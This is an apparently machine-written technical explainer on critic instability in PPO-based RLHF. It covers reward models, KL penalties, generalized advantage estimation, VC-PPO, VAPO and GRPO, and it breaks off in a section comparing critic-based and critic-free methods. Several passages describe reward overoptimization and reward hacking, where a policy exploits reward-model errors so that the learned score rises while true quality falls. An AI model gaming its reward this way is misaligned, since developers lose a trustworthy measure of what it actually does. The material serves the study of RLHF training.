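# Critic instability in PPO-based RLHF and the proposal to cure it with pessimistic reward-model ensembles

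## How PPO trains a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a network learns to predict which response they will prefer, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the network scores more highly. Classical RLHF uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the training algorithm. PPO is an actor-critic method, meaning it trains two networks side by side. The language model is called the policy, or actor. The critic predicts from an unfinished response how much reward the finished response will earn.

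Critic instability is a training failure in which the critic's loss rises, its gradients grow large and its predictions become useless. PPO uses those predictions to compute every update to the language model, so the damage can spread. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) still described stable RLHF training as a puzzle. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), unreliable value estimates were one reason open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained without one. Interest in critics has since revived because of strong reported results from newer critic-based methods.

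### The reward

A reward model gives a score to any prompt and response. It is trained on a set of prompts, each with two responses and a human judgement of which is better. To build one, Zheng and colleagues took a language model with seven billion parameters and replaced the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number at the last token. They trained the English version on 160,000 comparisons.

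The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, a) is the score of response a to prompt x, the probability that people prefer response a¹ to response a² is

P(a¹ ≻ a² | x) = exp r(x, a¹) / [exp r(x, a¹) + exp r(x, a²)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The loss on each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human choice. This loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1 point and 1.31 when it trails by 1 point.

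The reward model's fit to the comparisons depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the common practice of shifting the scores so that the starting model's responses average zero, to keep PPO stable.

The scores are also fallible. When a user asked for an Iraqi recipe, the reward model of Zheng and colleagues favoured a helpful-sounding answer with factual errors over the response that annotators preferred, which asked for more details. A policy under training can learn to exploit errors like this one (overoptimization). RLHF therefore adds a charge for moving away from the starting model. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, write the resulting reward as

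r̃(x, a) = r(x, a) − η log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)]

where π(a|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π₀(a|x) is its probability under the starting model, and η sets the strength of the charge. If the two probabilities agree, the logarithm is zero and the response keeps its full score. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already combined a reward model fitted to human choices with a penalty of this kind.

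The logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the penalty splits into one deduction per token. If η is 0.05 and the policy has doubled the probability of some token, the deduction for that token is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A hundred such tokens add up to a deduction of about 3.5 points, enough to cancel a large lead in the reward model's score.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reported that human ratings were poor with no penalty and with a penalty coefficient η of 2, and that the best values of η were around 0.01 to 0.02. Lin and colleagues went no lower than 0.05 in their comparison of penalties. These values are hard to compare directly because η weighs the penalty against the reward model's score, and the scale of that score differs between reward models.

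### Four models, two in training

PPO in this form keeps at least four models loaded:

- The policy writes the responses.
- The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, supplies the probabilities π₀ for the KL penalty.
- The reward model, also frozen, scores finished responses.
- The critic predicts the return from unfinished ones.

Training changes only the policy and the critic. All four are typically large language models, so memory is a constant constraint.

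The critic and the reward model have different jobs and are separate networks from the first update. They are easy to confuse, partly because practitioners often start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model gives one number for a complete response and stays fixed, while the critic gives a number at every token, and its prediction target changes as the policy changes.

Each round of training starts with the policy generating a batch of responses, 512 of them in the PPO runs of Lin and colleagues. The reward model scores each response, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty, and the critic makes a prediction at every token. PPO then works through the batch in small portions, updating the policy and the critic as it goes. In those runs, it made two passes over each batch. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

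### What the critic predicts

PPO treats writing a response as a series of decisions about which token comes next. The state sₜ before token t consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. Each token needs a reward rₜ, but the reward model produces only one score per response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the last token receives the whole score minus its own KL deduction, and every earlier token receives only its KL deduction.

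The return from token t is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor γ, but responses always end, so Shen and colleagues set γ to 1, and the formulas below omit it. The critic's prediction V(sₜ) estimates the expected return. If the policy finished the same partial response a thousand times, V(sₜ) should match the average of the thousand returns.

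The critic learns by regression. After each batch, PPO adjusts it to reduce the average of

(V(sₜ) − R̂ₜ)²

over all tokens, where R̂ₜ is the target. In the simplest version, which Zheng and colleagues give, the target is the return that the response actually collected.

The critic is meant to reduce the number of responses PPO needs to learn which tokens help. Consider a response of 200 tokens that scores 1, and ignore the KL penalty. Without any prediction along the way, every token receives the same credit of 1, including tokens that made the response worse. Helpful tokens would still stand out because they would appear more often in responses that score well, but only over a very large number of responses. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that the noise in such estimates grows with the length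 of the episode, since the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others.

A good critic reduces the noise by predicting the final reward at each earlier token. If its prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when a particular token appears, that token probably helped, and PPO can credit it with the rise. But errors in the prediction bias the credit. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias more harmful than noise, because it can lead training to a poor result even with enough samples to average out the noise.

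### From predictions to updates

The quantity that PPO needs for each token is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than the policy's average choice at that point. The building block is the one-step error

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which adds the token's own reward to the change in the critic's prediction. After the last token nothing remains to collect, so V is zero there. With a perfect critic, δₜ would equal the true advantage on average. Real critics are imperfect, and generalized advantage estimation (GAE) hedges by adding later errors with shrinking weights:

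Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the advantage is δₜ alone and depends heavily on the critic. At λ = 1 the advantage is the observed return minus V(sₜ), because each later prediction is added in one error and subtracted in the next, so they cancel out.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers with three tokens: "It's", "Canberra" and a full stop. The reward model gives the response a score of 1, and this example omits the KL penalty. Suppose also that the critic predicts 0.6 before the response begins, 0.8 after "It's", and 0.2 after "Canberra". The last prediction is much too low, since the response is about to score 1.

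| Token | Prediction before it | Reward | δ | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Canberra | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| . | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backward from the last token, since each one equals the token's own δ plus λ times the next token's advantage. For "Canberra" that gives −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 at λ = 1, and −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 at λ = 0.5. The response and its reward are the same in both columns, but PPO makes "Canberra", the correct answer, more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 0.5.

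If the critic had correctly predicted 0.9 after "Canberra" instead of 0.2, the advantage of "Canberra" at λ = 0.5 would be 0.15 instead of −0.2, and that of "It's" would be 0.275 instead of 0.1. At λ = 1, only the full stop's advantage would change, from 0.8 to 0.1. The error is less serious at λ = 1 because the prediction before a token does not depend on which token the policy then picks, so a wrong prediction makes individual updates noisier without shifting their average direction.

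λ can affect the critic's own training too. The observed return is 1 at every position in the example, so with that target the mean squared error of the original predictions is 0.28. Many implementations use a different target, the advantage plus the old prediction. At λ = 0.5 this gives targets of 0.7, 0.6 and 1.0, and the critic learns partly from its own earlier estimates.

PPO's contribution is to limit how far the policy moves on the strength of these numbers. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average over tokens of

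min[ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â]

where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.36. The limit made a large difference in their tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the same method with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

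Clipping limits the size of each step, but the sign of the advantage still determines its direction. In the example at λ = 0.5, PPO would lower the probability of "Canberra" in small steps.

Lin and colleagues found that the critic's loss rose sharply before or just as their language models collapsed into refusals and unfinished sentences. They pointed to a remedy from earlier work, which is to score each response with several reward models and train on a pessimistic (deliberately low) combination of the scores. They did not try it because they lacked the computing resources to load several reward models at once.

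## What critic collapse is, and how it differs from overoptimization

Lin and colleagues came across the failing critic in a side experiment while studying the alignment tax, the loss of older skills such as translation and reading comprehension during RLHF. For most of the work they used a simpler method than PPO. They generated 32 responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward-model score, and fine-tuned the language model on the responses they kept. They also ran PPO, partly to compare their own remedy for the tax with a KL penalty. The PPO runs, on a model with three billion parameters, kept breaking down, and the team describes what it tried in an appendix.

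### The breakdown and the attempted repairs

Lin and colleagues took the usual precautions of fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses for one epoch before PPO, adding a KL penalty, and running the final settings with three random seeds to keep the best model. Training could still end in refusals and unfinished sentences. The warning signs they list are a shorter average response, unfinished sentences in randomly displayed samples, and a sudden drop in reward, after which the model did not recover.

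In a grid search, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best trade-off between reward and stability for training all of the model's weights. A batch size of 512 was a compromise, since 128 and 2,048 were both unstable. Two passes over each batch worked best.

In theory, a smaller KL coefficient η should allow a higher reward, and it did as the researchers lowered η from 0.3 to 0.05. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05, a result they saw across more than 20 independent runs. They also suggest that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, may reach a higher reward simply because it does not collapse so early.

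The researchers searched several training logs for the cause of the collapse and found that critic loss rose "before (or simultaneously)" with it. The PPO library they used multiplied the critic's loss by 0.1, which suggested to them that the critic might need different training from the policy. They tried a higher learning rate for the critic, a lower one, and one that changed every ten batches. None significantly improved stability or final reward.

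Lin and colleagues didn't have enough compute for the reward ensemble, so they borrowed a less demanding method from the developers of PaLM, a Google language model, who had rolled back pre-training whenever the loss spiked. Lin and colleagues saved their models at every iteration. After a collapse, they went back to the policy from three iterations before the failure, gave it a newly initialized critic, and trained only the critic for one iteration before resuming. The policy then reached a much higher reward, but training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations.

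### What the terms mean

Critic instability, with its rising loss, growing gradients and useless predictions, is a fault in the critic's own training. Explained variance is a common gauge of how well the predictions track the returns:

EV = 1 − Var(R̂ − V) / Var(R̂)

where R̂ is the return and V is the prediction. Perfect predictions give 1. A critic that outputs the same number for every response gives 0, and a negative value means that the predictions are worse than a constant.

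The loss alone is a poor gauge, because even a perfect critic has one. If R is the return from a given partial response, the average squared error is

E[(V − R)²] = (V − E[R])² + Var(R)

The first term is the critic's error, and the second is the spread of the returns, which no critic can remove. A rising critic loss may therefore mean that the critic is getting worse or that the policy's returns have become more spread out. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) splits the size of the critic's gradients into the same two parts.

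Collapse is a sudden fall in the policy's reward and output quality from which training does not recover. Critic instability can cause it, but so can other problems, such as too high a policy learning rate, so a collapse alone does not prove that the critic is at fault.

In overoptimization, errors in the reward model let the learned reward keep rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing human judges with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the proxies. As optimization went on, the gold score rose and later fell.

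One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold score fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. To take made-up values, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. The gold score then peaks at a gain of 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At a divergence of 9, or the best of about 22,000, the gain is down to 0.75.

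Overoptimization does not require a faulty critic, since it also occurs in best-of-n sampling, which has no critic and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues also trained with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and again the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. A weak KL penalty evidently need not lead to the kind of breakdown that Lin and colleagues saw with a coefficient below 0.05, although the two groups used different models and reward scales. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

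Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define overoptimization as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. They also worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the preference data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up, the achievable gain grows roughly as

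√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further movement brings no more true reward and risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. The law comes from a simplified model of choosing among random options, and it closely fitted the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to four billion parameters.

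The two faults leave different traces in a training log:

| Measure | Overoptimization | Collapse reported by Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Keeps rising | Drops suddenly |
| True quality | Falls, often after an early gain | Falls abruptly, with refusals and unfinished sentences |
| Critic loss | May stay steady | Rises before the collapse or along with it |
| Response length | Often grows | Shrinks |

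The learned reward is the most useful of these for telling critic collapse from overoptimization. Length is less useful because it depends on what the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrated refusals, a policy could learn to write short refusals, and its samples would look like those of Lin and colleagues. But the learned reward would be rising, and the fault would be overoptimization.

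Even a drop in reward can be ambiguous, because PPO maximizes the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Suppose the score rises by 1 point while the summed log-ratio in the penalty rises by 30. At η = 0.05 the penalty grows by 1.5 points, so the total falls by half a point. Lin and colleagues mention a drop in "reward value", which could refer to either the score or the total. Logging both would show which one fell.

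### When an exploit upsets the critic

Overoptimization can also make the critic unstable. Suppose a policy's responses to some prompt score 1 or 3 with equal probability. A perfect critic predicts 2 before the response begins, and its mean squared error is 1. The policy then starts using a phrase that the reward model scores too highly. Half of its responses now score 10, and the other half score 2.

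A critic that still predicts 2 is off by 8 on half of the responses, so its mean squared error is 32. Even a perfect critic, predicting 6, would have a mean squared error of 16. In the log, the average reward has tripled and the critic loss has risen 32-fold, while the responses have gotten worse.

At this stage the run is overoptimizing, and the critic's predictions lag behind the rewards. If they catch up, the critic's loss comes back down, reaching zero if every response ends up scoring 10, but the policy may break down before that happens.

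In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report runs that went from overoptimization to collapse. They trained four language models with ordinary PPO on a public set of human comparisons and used another language model to judge the responses. Gemma 2 9B overoptimized between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps. At about 2,600 steps, the learned reward itself collapsed, and the win rate against the starting model fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B followed much the same pattern. Gemma 2 2B overoptimized without collapsing, and Qwen3-4B improved gradually throughout.

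Fu and colleagues suggest that very large scores increase the spread of the returns, which makes the critic's regression harder and the policy updates too aggressive. They propose subtracting a reference response's score from each response's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example above, if the reference response scores 2, the exploit would earn just under 1 instead of 10, and an ordinary response would earn 0.5 instead of 2.

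With this bounded reward, the critic loss was steadier and the models that had collapsed trained stably. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which trains no critic, and this fits their explanation. But bounding the reward also limits how much reward the policy can get from an exploit, so we can't tell from these runs how much of the benefit came through the critic.

### The "pattern collapse" of 2023

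Zheng and colleagues used the word "collapse" for a different failure. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO on 20,000 prompts about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness. The reward climbed and the training loss converged smoothly, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the higher-scoring responses better. The model had settled into particular patterns that earned abnormally high scores. The distribution of scores on validation data stayed the same during stable training but grew a long tail once these patterns became dominant.

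They called this pattern "collapse" and described the model as over-optimized. Under the definitions used here it is overoptimization, since the learned reward never dropped. Responses also became longer, whereas they became shorter in the failure that Lin and colleagues reported.

Since neither the reward nor the loss gave any warning, Zheng and colleagues compared good runs with bad ones to find better signals. Response length, KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity (how uncertain the policy is about its own next token) proved informative. In the bad runs, length and divergence grew while perplexity fell, as the model assigned higher probability to its repeated patterns. An alarm triggered by a drop in reward would have missed this failure, although it would have caught the one Lin and colleagues describe.

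They then tested a long list of stabilizing tricks, several of which act on the reward:

- Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference.
- Subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result to a fixed band did steady training. With a band of ±0.3 the run looked stable for a while, but the warning metrics kept drifting, which suggested that pattern collapse would come with longer training.
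- Wider bands gave higher rewards late in training, but Zheng and colleagues cautioned that higher rewards did not mean better responses in human evaluation.
- Normalizing and clipping the advantages had similar effects and was harder to tune.

Only limits on the policy itself gave lasting stability. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 worked well. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of tokens, also worked well, but changing the bonus's clipping threshold by just 10% made training fail. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended the KL penalty. Their coefficient matches the lowest value that worked for Lin and colleagues, but this may be a coincidence.

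The critic's initialization mattered less. Zheng and colleagues started it either as a copy of the reward model or as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, and the runs converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before PPO helped, which they attributed to better advantage estimates early on. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines this pre-training with reward normalization and clipping, a KL penalty, a clipped critic loss and several smaller measures. Training with PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. On harmlessness prompts, human annotators preferred the resulting English model to the model before PPO 62% of the time, and preferred the earlier model 5% of the time.

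The tricks that worked best in this study kept the policy from moving far, as one would expect when the reward model is at fault. They are little help in repairing a failing critic. Both 2023 studies are now mainly of historical interest, since they used small models and plain versions of PPO that newer critic-based methods have modified. Pre-training the critic is still used, however. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave every method in their comparison 30 steps of critic training before the policy's first update.

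### Cause or symptom

The rise in critic loss that Lin and colleagues saw has at least three possible explanations. The critic may have failed first and misdirected the policy's updates. The policy may have degraded first and started producing responses whose returns the critic could not predict. Or one fault, such as an oversized update, may have damaged both.

The timing does not show whether the critic's failure caused the policy's or resulted from it. PPO measures the critic's loss on responses the policy has just generated. If an update breaks the policy, the next batch contains broken responses, and the reward drops and the critic loss jumps at the same time. A critic loss that rises first looks more like a cause, but a problem in the policy can also raise the critic's squared error before it lowers the average reward.

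Suppose the responses score 2 on average, the critic predicts 2 for each, and its loss is 1. A policy update then lowers the score of a tenth of the responses to −3. The average reward falls only to 1.5, which is easy to miss on a noisy curve. But each of the worse responses has a squared error of 25, so the critic loss jumps to about 3.4. The problem is therefore noticeable in the critic loss first, even though it started in the policy.

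The repairs that Lin and colleagues tried don't settle the question either. The changes in learning rate may have failed because the critic was not the problem, or because they were the wrong fix for it. The restart brought back an older policy, replaced the critic, and paused the policy's training for an iteration, all at once. It also gave each run another attempt at a high reward. Restarting the same saved policy once with its old critic and once with a new one would have been more informative. But the collapse quickly returned, which suggests that the errors built up in the old critic were not the whole problem.

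*LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of multi-turn reinforcement-learning tasks for language models, reports a similar pattern, mainly in a maze task. The policy improved for a while and then collapsed, and the developers were uncertain why. Their critic was a single layer on top of the policy's network. When the critic and policy share layers, a bad critic update can change the policy directly, without going through the advantages, unless the code prevents it.

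Testing whether poor critic training causes collapse requires an experiment that changes only the critic's training. Zhou and colleagues ran one on coding problems with verifiable rewards, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. None of their three runs with modified critic training collapsed, while two of the three comparison runs did. This is direct evidence that poor critic training can cause a collapse, but six runs is a small sample. If two of the six would have collapsed regardless of how the critic was trained, there was a one in five chance that both would be in the comparison group.

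A critic can also look healthy after the policy has collapsed. In one of their logged runs, which used a different critic method, explained variance came close to 1 only after the collapse, perhaps because a broken policy's returns are easy to predict.

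## How far the policy update relies on the critic

A critic with bad predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction or just make its updates noisier, depending largely on λ. This setting controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the observed return and how much on the critic's later predictions.

### How a critic's error enters the advantage

Let e(s) be the critic's error at state s, meaning its prediction minus the true expected return. Each one-step error δₜ contains two predictions, so it picks up e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). Adding these up with GAE's weights and collecting terms gives

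error in Âₜ = −e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) [e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

The series stops at the end of the response, where V is zero.

In the capital-of-Australia example, the critic's prediction after "Canberra" was too low by 0.7. When computing the advantage of "Canberra", this is an error at the next state and has weight 1 − λ, so it lowered the advantage by 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and had no effect at λ = 1.

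The first term, −e(sₜ), cancels out on average because it is the same for every token the policy might pick. If a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the basic policy-gradient rule moves the first token's raw score by 0.3 times the advantage when the policy picks the first token, and by −0.7 times the advantage when it picks the second. An error that adds 5 to both advantages therefore contributes 5 × (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7) on average, which is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove that, in general, subtracting any quantity that depends only on what came before the token leaves the average update unchanged.

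At λ = 1 the critic's errors cancel only on average, so a single batch can still be far off. If true advantages are around 1 and the critic's errors are around 5, training needs roughly 25 times as many responses for equally precise updates. PPO's clipping also makes the cancellation inexact, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently and a large error can flip an advantage's sign. A critic that has failed completely can therefore still disrupt training, mainly through noise.

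Errors at later states do more harm, because those states depend on which token the policy picked. If the critic overrates the states that follow one particular token, PPO makes that token more likely, and a larger batch reduces the noise but not this bias. With n predictions still to come, the weights on these later errors add up to 1 − λⁿ. This sum is 0 at λ = 1, but 0.994 at λ = 0.95 with 100 predictions to come, so in that case the later errors count almost in full.

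When λ is below 1, a critic error that is the same at every unfinished state changes how long the responses get. The formula then reduces to −eλⁿ, where n is the number of predictions after the token. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the critic predicts 0.5 too little at every unfinished state. A token that ends the response has no predictions after it, so its advantage is 0.5 too high. A token followed by 50 more predictions gets an extra 0.5 × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.04. PPO will therefore favour stopping even if both responses would earn the same reward. If the critic predicts too much, PPO will favour going on. At λ = 1 both tokens get the same extra 0.5, which cancels.

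### How quickly the final reward fades

In RLHF, nearly all of the reward arrives at the last token. That reward has weight λᵏ in the advantage of a token k positions earlier.

| Tokens before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

At λ = 0.95, the observed reward has practically no direct effect on the update for a token 1,000 places from the end. This does no harm if the critic is accurate, since its predictions already reflect the reward the response is likely to earn. But if the critic is inaccurate, its errors almost entirely determine what the policy learns about early tokens.

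A λ of 0.95 is a common default in RLHF. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces it to simulated robotics and Atari games, where rewards accumulate along the way and the total is very noisy. A language model usually gets one bounded score at the end, so the case for relying on the critic's predictions is weaker.

The final reward also has less weight in the critic's training targets for earlier tokens if those targets use the same λ. At λ = 0.95, each target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average, so an unexpected reward first corrects the predictions near the end of the response, and the correction takes many updates to reach earlier tokens. With λ = 1, the critic regresses on the observed return, which Yuan and colleagues consider more stable.

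The drawback of λ = 1 for the policy is noise. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that in simulated control tasks, λ = 0.97 gave fast progress at first, but larger values did better in the end. Early in training, any roughly correct update direction helps, so consistency matters more than accuracy. Later, the bias from a smaller λ starts to limit how much the policy improves.

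### Starting the critic from the reward model

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance encountered critic bias when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, where the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the experiment had no learned reward to exploit. The critic started as a reward model, and the policy and the critic both used λ = 0.95.

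Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The checker evaluated only the final answer, so it was unlikely to favour short responses. The researchers therefore examined the advantages and found that earlier tokens in a response had higher advantages.

They trace this to the reward model being trained only on complete responses. It tends to give unfinished responses low scores, and the more is missing, the lower the score. When it is used as the critic, its predictions therefore rise as the response nears completion, and each small rise counts as a positive δ whether or not the token was good.

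Yuan and colleagues conclude that PPO learns to favour early tokens and so shortens the responses. This explanation is probably incomplete, because an error that depends only on a token's position would cancel like any other baseline. The likely cause is the bias towards stopping, since if the critic underrates unfinished responses, then at λ = 0.95 ending a response looks better than continuing it.

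Their remedy, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

- **Value pretraining.** Before PPO starts, the policy stays fixed and generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their observed returns. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of values and then which tokens help.
- **Separate values of λ.** The critic trains with λ = 1, while the policy keeps a lower value, such as 0.95.

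After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed. Zheng and colleagues had found that the critic's starting point made little difference, but they trained a chat model on a learned reward. In long chains of thought, an initial bias can build up over many more tokens.

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO correctly answered 48.8% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 38.9% for GRPO, which has no critic. The advantage was largely confined to mathematics, which made up most of the training data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 49.4%. On Codeforces programming problems, VC-PPO scored 12.8% and GRPO 12.6%.

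The researchers tested variants with a shorter context of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The λ = 1 setting has no bias from the critic's later predictions, but it scored 12 points below λ = 0.99, which shows how much noise can lower the score.

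The amount of value pretraining also mattered. In another comparison, accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The researchers suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

VC-PPO without separate values of λ also scored 29.4%. Its AIME and GPQA scores are identical to those of the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so that variant may have used λ = 1 for both networks. If it did, the comparison shows that the policy does better with λ below 1, but not whether the critic needs λ = 1.

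Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy can use λ below 1 with any value function without adding bias. Their derivation removes only the prediction at the current token, so the later predictions remain in the advantage. According to Schulman and colleagues' analysis, these predictions bias the update whenever they are wrong. VC-PPO reduces this bias by improving the critic, but the policy at λ = 0.95 still depends heavily on the critic.

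### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.36 at the start of a 20-token answer and effectively zero at the start of a long chain of thought. A follow-up from the same company, by Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, sets the policy's λ separately for each response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

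where l is the number of tokens and α is a constant, which they set to 0.05. This gives 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000.

The change greatly increases the final reward's weight near the end of long responses. In a 10,000-token response, the weight is about 0.37 at 500 tokens from the end, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹² at a fixed λ of 0.95. But at the first token of any long response, it is about e⁻¹ᐟᵅ, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ with α = 0.05. VAPO thus makes reliance on the critic more even across response lengths, but that reliance is still substantial.

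VAPO combines this rule with value pretraining, separate values of λ and four other changes, most of which concern the policy's loss and how it samples responses. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 5% for plain PPO and 50% for DAPO, which has no critic. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60% and 61%, and none crashed.

Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

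| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate values of λ | 33% |
| Without length-adjusted λ | 45% |
| Without a looser upper clipping limit | 46% |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53% |
| Without extra training on correct answers | 54% |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55% |

The three largest drops come from removing components that involve the critic or how the policy uses it. Without value pretraining, the model collapsed in the same way as under plain PPO, answering directly instead of reasoning. VAPO still depends on the critic for most of a long response, so its stability seems to come mainly from a better critic. But the drops add up to far more than the total gain over plain PPO, so the components depend on one another and their separate contributions are uncertain.

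How to train a critic remained an open question after VAPO. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that EasyPPO, which also deals with noisy returns and truncated responses, consistently outperformed VAPO.

### Removing the critic

Without a critic, the policy needs some other estimate of what a response should have earned. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets one by generating several responses to the same prompt and averaging their rewards. If response i earns rᵢ, every token in it has the advantage

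Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the successful response has an advantage of 1.73, and every token of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the rewards don't change the policy.

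GRPO resembles PPO at λ = 1, where the advantage is the observed return minus a baseline. PPO's baseline is the critic's prediction at each token, while GRPO uses one number for the whole response. A variant called Dr. GRPO is closer still because it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO has no critic whose errors could affect the update, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token helped or hurt.

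*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic requires extra memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO, which has no critic, often needs many more responses per prompt than PPO because each advantage depends entirely on the other responses in the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

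### When a critic is worth having

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods maximized the same policy objective and differed mainly in how they estimated the advantage. PPO used VAPO's rule for λ with three values of α. For long responses, the weight on the observed return at the first token is about 0.00005 with α = 0.1, 0.14 with α = 0.5 and 0.51 with α = 1.5.

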